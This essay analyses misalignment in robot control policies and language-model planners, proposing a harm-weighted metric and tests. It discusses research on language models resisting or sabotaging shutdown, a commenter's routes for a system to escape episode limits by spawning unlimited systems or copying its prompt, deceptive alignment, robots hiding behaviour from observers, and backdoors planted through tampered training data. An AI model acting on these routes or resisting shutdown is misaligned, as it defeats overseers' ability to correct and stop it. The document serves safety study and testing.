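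To rediscover self-protection, a system still has to adopt the goal it is given, rather than let the words trigger a habit. It has to know that people can switch it off and that this would stop the task. Since nobody told it to protect itself, it has to plan to do so, and it needs an available action that would protect it. GPT-OSS-20B showed a harmless version of this planning when it fetched a key to get through a locked door. π0.5 also receives a new instruction for every task, but nothing in the experiments on it suggests that it represents its own power supply, and it learned largely from demonstrations even to reopen an empty gripper.

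But if the context supplies the goal, it can also supply limits. A developer could tell the system that obeying a shutdown command matters more than any task. In Google DeepMind's investigation, the resistance disappeared when the prompt made this priority clear. In the larger study, clearer and stronger instructions also changed the models' behaviour, but the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing rules.

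Developers can also keep tasks short. One commenter under *Two Tales* recommends brief episodes in which people can check the results and the system cannot access its earlier thoughts. Another replies that a capable system could get around such limits within one episode, by building a second system with no time limit or by sending its own prompt to fresh copies of itself. Either would bring back a lasting goal. But the system would need to be skilled enough to do this unnoticed, and its current task would have to make the effort worthwhile.

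Even with rediscovery, some arguments for AI danger still depend on longer-term goals. A system that aims only to clear today's tables has no reason to behave well today so that it can pursue a different aim next year. The commenter who proposed the escape routes agrees that deceptive alignment, as the essay describes it, requires preferences that extend beyond the episode.

### What each argument needs

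In the table, "persistence" means that the same end carries over between contexts, and "self-knowledge" means that the system knows relevant facts about its situation, such as that it is in training or that people can switch it off.

| Argument | Represented end | Planning | Persistence | Self-knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retargetability theorem, as proved | No | No | No | No |
| Goal misgeneralization, as a claim about behaviour | No | No | Only of the behaviour | No |
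| Pressure toward coherence | Yes, or several in conflict | No | Enough for the conflict to recur | Only if the system corrects itself |
| Instrumental convergence with a fresh goal in each context | Yes, from the context | Yes | No | Yes, to resist shutdown |
| Reward maximization, ending in takeover | Yes, reward | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes |
| Deceptive alignment | Yes | Yes | Yes, after training | Yes |

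A robot arm that replays movements can meet the conditions in the first two rows. A language-model planner that directs the arm may meet the condition in the fourth, even if it has no goal that lasts beyond its current task.

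## What does misalignment mean for a policy without a portable goal?

If misalignment means having the wrong goals, the word can't apply to a robot arm that puts soup on the floor out of habit. Some definitions put less weight on goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several and quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who applies the word to unintended behaviour only if it results from problems with a system's objectives. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) don't require this in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*. They call a robot misaligned if its behaviour violates the values of the people affected or of society, even when its user means well. One of their examples is a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but crushes the chips.

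For a policy that may have no goal, we can define misalignment as a harmful mismatch between the behaviour people intend in each situation and the behaviour the policy has learned to produce there. As a formula,

$$M(\pi)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_{b\,\notin\, I(s)}\pi(b\mid s)\,H(b,s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often situation $s$ occurs in use, $I(s)$ is the set of behaviours people would accept in it, $\pi(b\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy produces behaviour $b$, and $H(b,s)$ is the expected harm from $b$ in $s$. None of these terms refers to a goal inside the policy. $M$ is calculated over the situations the robot meets in use, so a policy with a perfect benchmark score can still have a high $M$.

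The set $I(s)$ has to be fixed in advance. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that people can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards, which would make misalignment a catch-all explanation for failure. If a robot puts a glass where its user asked and an earthquake then knocks the glass off the shelf, the robot was not misaligned.

### Misalignment or plain unreliability?

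One could object that this definition only renames unreliability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misalignment, in which an AI does something it knows its developer didn't intend, from mistakes, in which it causes harm without realising it. By this standard, the soup on the floor is a mistake. Using one word for both could lead people to prepare for the wrong problem, because a system that knowingly acts against its developers may work around their safeguards, while one that makes mistakes won't.

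On the other side, *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) treats robots carrying out tasks nobody requested as a problem of "intent alignment". Such a robot often does the wrong thing skilfully and repeatedly because it learned to in training. Calling it unreliable would suggest instead that it tried to do the right thing and failed.

A useful test is whether the harm would remain if the policy carried out its learned behaviour flawlessly. If an arm reaches for the right bowl and fumbles it, more skill would solve the problem, so this is unreliability. If an arm smoothly carries soup to where the basket used to be, more skill would only make it deliver the soup to the wrong place more precisely. This second failure is similar enough to misaligned goals to be called misalignment, since greater competence doesn't help in either case. But the term should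 not suggest that the robot will also resist correction.

### The wrong behaviour, or the right one in the wrong place

Jang and colleagues tested whether policies stay still when they have nothing to do. They gave six policies an empty instruction in 200 starting scenes from LIBERO's Goal suite. Every policy started moving in every run, and π0.5 completed one of the scene's ten tasks in 94% of its runs, most often putting the bowl on the plate. They also gave two versions of GR00T impossible instructions, such as "eat the cream cheese", and these versions completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs.

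This is unsurprising because no demonstration shows an arm declining a task, and some datasets leave out the moments when it stands still. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies. A separate program worked better by comparing the first movements a policy proposed for the given instruction with those it proposed for an empty one, and holding the arm still if they were nearly the same. This stopped five of the policies on almost all meaningless inputs, but for π0.5 it let some through and blocked 22% of genuine requests.

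In other failures, the policy selects a suitable behaviour but performs it in the wrong place. The clearest example is the arms that closed their grippers where an object used to stand. Fei and colleagues found a related pattern in several policies, including π0. Adding distracting objects to a scene hardly affected their success, but moving the target lowered it sharply. A test that only adds distracting objects would therefore miss this failure.

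### Behaviour that continues after a countermand

*DeRail* (2026) studies what happens when someone changes the instruction while the arm is moving. π0.5 completed the new task in 90.0% of runs if the change came after 10 steps, but in only 34.4% if it came after 25. The researchers discarded any commands left over from the old instruction, so those commands can't explain the failures.

They also trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 recordings in which the instruction was "remain still" and the arm did not move. In 50 runs, they then gave it this instruction partway through another task. Over the next 100 steps, the gripper travelled 41 centimetres on average, and it always ended at least 10 centimetres from where it was when the instruction came. Because they gave the instruction only after the arm had started moving, the test doesn't show whether the policy had failed to learn it or had learned it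 but couldn't apply it mid-task.

Images of the gripper close to an object seem to make the policy continue its movement. In another test, researchers instructed OpenVLA-OFT to "remain still" while it was approaching a bowl, and it lifted the bowl in all 20 runs. It still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 runs when they hid everything in the images except the robot and the bowl. It never lifted the bowl when they hid the robot in one camera's view and froze the other camera's image.

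A policy that abandons its task can still cause harm. In *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an ordinary policy begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a version trained not to do it. Some of these versions never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but always did when they took over halfway. Others abandoned a forbidden task by dropping the bottle they were holding.

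To fix this, Liu and colleagues trained the policy to hold still, without changing its grip, at every stage of the forbidden task. It then completed forbidden tasks in 1.3% of runs after taking over, with no recorded drops or falls, and still did most other tasks well. This teaches a policy never to finish a particular task, which is different from teaching it to stop when told. Holding still must also be safe, which it would not be for an arm holding a towel over a flame.

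### Harmless steps and harmful intentions

A planner can cause harm with commands that are each harmless on their own. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, had 23 language models plan tasks for robots without telling them which actions were dangerous. In one task, a robot had to clean a television, and the plan was to pour cleaning solution onto a rag and wipe the screen. Both steps are ordinary, but a soaked rag can drip into the television.

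The model that was best at planning failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of the tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. For each model, the share of tasks with a plan that was both workable and safe was close to

$$S\approx F\times A,$$

where $F$ is the share of tasks with a workable plan and $A$ is the share with a plan that avoided danger, workable or not. For the best planner, this gives $0.996\times0.716\approx0.71$. Among the 18 open models, $F$ ranged from 0.4% to 99.3% and rose strongly with size, while $A$ stayed between 38% and 57%. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the result gives no reason to assume that a better planner will be a proportionally safer one.

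Recognising individual hazards isn't enough for safe planning either. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark whose scenes contain 12 hazards on average, found that models can be good at recognising dangerous actions but still fail to produce safe long plans.

People with bad intentions can also use a policy to cause harm. Sinha and colleagues describe a range from users who test whether a robot will comply with a mildly unsafe request to attackers who want to do damage. The robot may do exactly what such a user intends, so $I(s)$ must also reflect what the builders and the people nearby would accept. An attacker may also tamper with the training data. Liu and colleagues tested a policy trained on tampered data to produce an attacker's chosen behaviour when a certain object was present, and it did so in 87.5% of runs. Their training method reduced this to zero, but it used examples of the tampered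 data, which a defender might not have.

None of these cases requires the policy to have malice of its own, but each needs a different remedy. Training on examples of standing still won't help an arm find a moved basket, and a better arm won't stop a planner from soaking the rag.

### Four harmful runs a day

The following calculation shows how rare failures add up. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a company's robots carry out 10,000 runs a day. In 1% of them, someone has moved an object. The robot goes to the old place in 80% of those cases, and 5% of these errors cause harm, such as a burn from spilled soup. The expected number of harmful runs a day is

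$$10{,}000\times0.01\times0.80\times0.05=4,$$

or 1,460 a year. This is one term of the sum that defines $M$, multiplied by the number of runs. The company could reduce it by making displaced objects rarer, by training the policy to find them, or by making errors less harmful, for example by letting the soup cool first. A policy like this would succeed in more than 99% of runs if it had no other faults, so its success rate would give little warning.

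If the harmful runs occurred independently, the daily number would vary moderately around four, reaching 12 or more about once in three years. But the robots all run copies of one policy, so a single change can make many of them fail together. Suppose objects are in their usual places on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day a supplier's new kitchen trays displace them in every run. The average is still four harmful runs a day, but 99 days have none and one day has 400.

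Copies of a policy also make poor backups for one another. In the invented example, a robot misses a displaced object in $0.01\times0.80=0.8\%$ of all runs. If a second robot's misses were independent of the first's, both would miss in $0.008^2=0.0064\%$ of runs. But the second robot faces the same displaced object, so both miss in $0.01\times0.80\times0.80=0.64\%$ of runs, 100 times as many. The figure could be higher, because this calculation assumes that the second robot has an independent 20% chance of finding the displaced object. If the policy never finds objects in certain positions, both robots will miss every object there.

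A limited search found no measurements of such correlations in robots that people use, but experiments suggest that failures depend heavily on the particular policy. OpenVLA-OFT usually succeeded from the starting layouts where π0.5 always failed. The policies that Jang and colleagues tested also differed in which task they performed most often when given an empty instruction. A second robot with a different policy might therefore be a better backup. But when copies share a fault, engineers who find and fix it in one can fix it in all of them.

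### What changes in the threat model

Arguments that AI could take over depend on a system that represents a goal and plans how to achieve it. A policy that does neither is unlikely to resist shutdown, conceal what it does or acquire resources, unless its training included such behaviour. Sinha and colleagues, however, expect that power seeking, deception and collusion could emerge in robots as means to their tasks, and point out that robots can gather physical resources and change their surroundings to avoid oversight. This concern is reasonable for a robot with a capable planner, but the experiments on policies such as π0.5 provide no evidence for it.

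Some failures can look like these threats. The arm that kept moving after "remain still" disobeyed an order to stop, but it did nothing to prevent anyone from cutting the power. A stop button that bypasses the policy would have worked, though the arm might have dropped what it was holding. One of Sinha and colleagues' examples of deception is a robot that sweeps trash under a rug. A policy could learn to do this without representing what anyone would believe about the floor, if its reward depended only on how the floor looked.

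The main danger of a policy without a portable goal is that it will fail in situations its developers didn't test, and nobody will notice. A robot arm may finish its usual movement and wait for the next instruction even though the soup is on the floor. Developers therefore can't rely on the policy to report or correct its own errors, and need a planner, a separate monitor or a person to do so.

Such errors may be less dangerous than deliberate ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* predicts that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misaligned goals. This seems right for a single robot arm in a kitchen. It is less reassuring for thousands of copies that handle medicine or hot oil, although people could stop even the worst accident without the robots trying to resist.

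### Systematic errors and incoherent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also expect accidents to matter more than the consistent pursuit of wrong goals. They ran language models at least 30 times on most questions and split the errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from one another. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

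On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were about as incoherent or more so. In a separate experiment, researchers trained networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

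The study involved no robots, but its method is easy to apply to one. Suppose someone moves an object 10 centimetres to the right, but a robot arm keeps closing its gripper around the old position, with a typical scatter of 1 centimetre. The squared bias is 100 and the variance is 1, so variance makes up about 1% of the error and the arm is extremely coherent by this measure.

Hägele and colleagues interpret bias as the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. That interpretation fails for this arm, because a motor program produces the same consistent error without pursuing anything. Low incoherence is therefore not evidence of a goal. The robots in these experiments often fail systematically, so "hot mess" doesn't describe them well either.

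The result also depends on how researchers group the runs. If the object moves 10 centimetres to the left in half of the scenes and 10 centimetres to the right in the other half, pooling the scenes makes the arm's errors average to zero, so a systematic error looks like noise. Researchers should repeat each scene with different random seeds and calculate the bias separately for each scene.

Whether a policy's errors count as coherent or incoherent also depends on what we measure. With an empty instruction, every policy in Jang and colleagues' study started moving every time, so this error was completely systematic. But in the same runs, the task a policy completed from a given starting scene often changed with the random seed.

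Hägele and colleagues' findings probably apply more directly to a robot's planner, which is a language model and may have to make many decisions in a row. Averaging several answers reduced variance in their experiments, but a robot can't average several attempts if the first one breaks the glass. It could compare several plans before moving, which would help with errors that vary from plan to plan but not with a mistake they all share.

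### What tests should measure

The definition of $M$ implies that testers need to know how often each situation occurs, what the policy does in it and how much harm results. They need records from real use to learn how often each situation occurs. To learn what the policy does, they should move and swap objects, change or remove the instruction, and give an order that cancels it at different stages of a run.

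Testing such situations deliberately also takes far fewer runs. If testers observe no harm in $n$ independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To show that the invented robots cause harm in fewer than 4 of 10,000 ordinary runs, testers would need about 7,500 harmless runs. The robots cause harm in 4% of runs with displaced objects, and ruling out a rate that high would take only about 75 harmless runs of that kind.

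Changes can also make each other worse. Fei and colleagues propose a measure of this. If $s_{00}$ is the success rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ are the rates with one change each, and $s_{11}$ is the rate with both, their measure is negative when

$$s_{11}\,s_{00}<s_{10}\,s_{01}.$$

For example, suppose a policy succeeds 95% of the time normally and 60% of the time when only the object or only the camera is moved. If the two effects multiplied, it would succeed in $0.6\times0.6/0.95\approx38\%$ of runs with both moved. If it succeeds in only 20%, moving both causes an additional problem that separate tests would miss.

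Testers also need to look at how a robot succeeds. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds checks to existing simulated tasks for eight kinds of safety problem, including excessive force, pushing other objects and tilting something that could spill. All 15 policies that completed over 90% of LIBERO tasks broke a safety rule in 18% to 28% of runs. In a kitchen benchmark, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke one. Some violations are minor, since pushing another object by more than 5 millimetres counts.

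Fan and colleagues therefore also measure severity. For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons, and the score rises from 0 at the limit to 1 at 400 newtons:

$$d=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ \text{force}-200)}{200}\right).$$

A contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 newtons scores 1, although both break the same rule. The limit draws on ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for contact between people and robots. Fan and colleagues use it only as an approximate guide because their scenes contain no people, and they do not present their limits as a safety certification.

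Force limits of this kind matter whatever a policy has learned, but a robot can stay within them and still do something people don't intend, such as putting a knife within a child's reach.

Two other benchmarks concern collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) checks whether robots that reach their destination also avoid collisions on the way. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) includes simulated people and tests whether vision-language models can recognise collisions in short video clips. The models often gave plausible answers that did not match the physical contact, especially when a robot hit its surroundings. A developer who wants to use such a model as a monitor should therefore test it too.

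Fan and colleagues check for harm in mostly familiar scenes, because they leave the original tasks unchanged. Fei and colleagues change the scenes but mainly record whether the robot succeeds. Running the safety checks on the changed scenes would come closer to measuring $M$. A good test would also record whether the robot, its planner or its monitor detected each failure, and whether a copy of the policy or a different policy failed in the same scene.

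### Signs that a goal has appeared

Policies could develop portable goals as they become more capable and as developers train them on rewards for results, give them memory and use them for longer tasks. The table lists signs that should lead developers to reconsider the finding that policies lack such goals.

| Sign | Another possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The policy removes an obstacle or finds a new means to a result | Its training included a similar solution | Require a combination of steps that it learned only separately |
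| It stops bringing about a result that separate training has made worthless | The extra training disrupted its behaviour in general | See whether it still does other tasks as often |
| It blocks a switch or a person reaching for one | Its usual movement happens to pass there | Compare with an identical switch that doesn't control the robot |
| It behaves differently when someone is watching | A person in view changes the camera image | Compare an observer who can intervene with one who can't |
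| It collects tools or access that its task doesn't require | Training rewarded collecting them | See whether it does so across unrelated tasks and uses them later |

The first two signs would show that a policy pursues an outcome. That alone wouldn't make it dangerous, but developers should then test whether it also represents people's ability to stop it. The other three are closer to the behaviour predicted in the takeover arguments. If any of them persisted after the check in its row, developers should treat the policy as a possible opponent and stop assuming it will leave their safeguards alone.

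Developers should apply goal-based threat models to a robot's language-model planner from the start, without waiting for these signs, because some language models have already sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. This holds even if the policy moving the robot's arm has only habits.

A policy that could conceal its goals might also hide these signs. But to conceal anything, a policy must represent an outcome, predict how people will react and plan around those reactions. Simpler forms of these abilities would probably appear earlier, in tests with lids and baskets where the policy has no reason to hide anything. Developers therefore need to repeat the tests after each major change in training and look for representations of outcomes inside the network. If capabilities grow quickly between two rounds of testing, developers could still miss the early signs.
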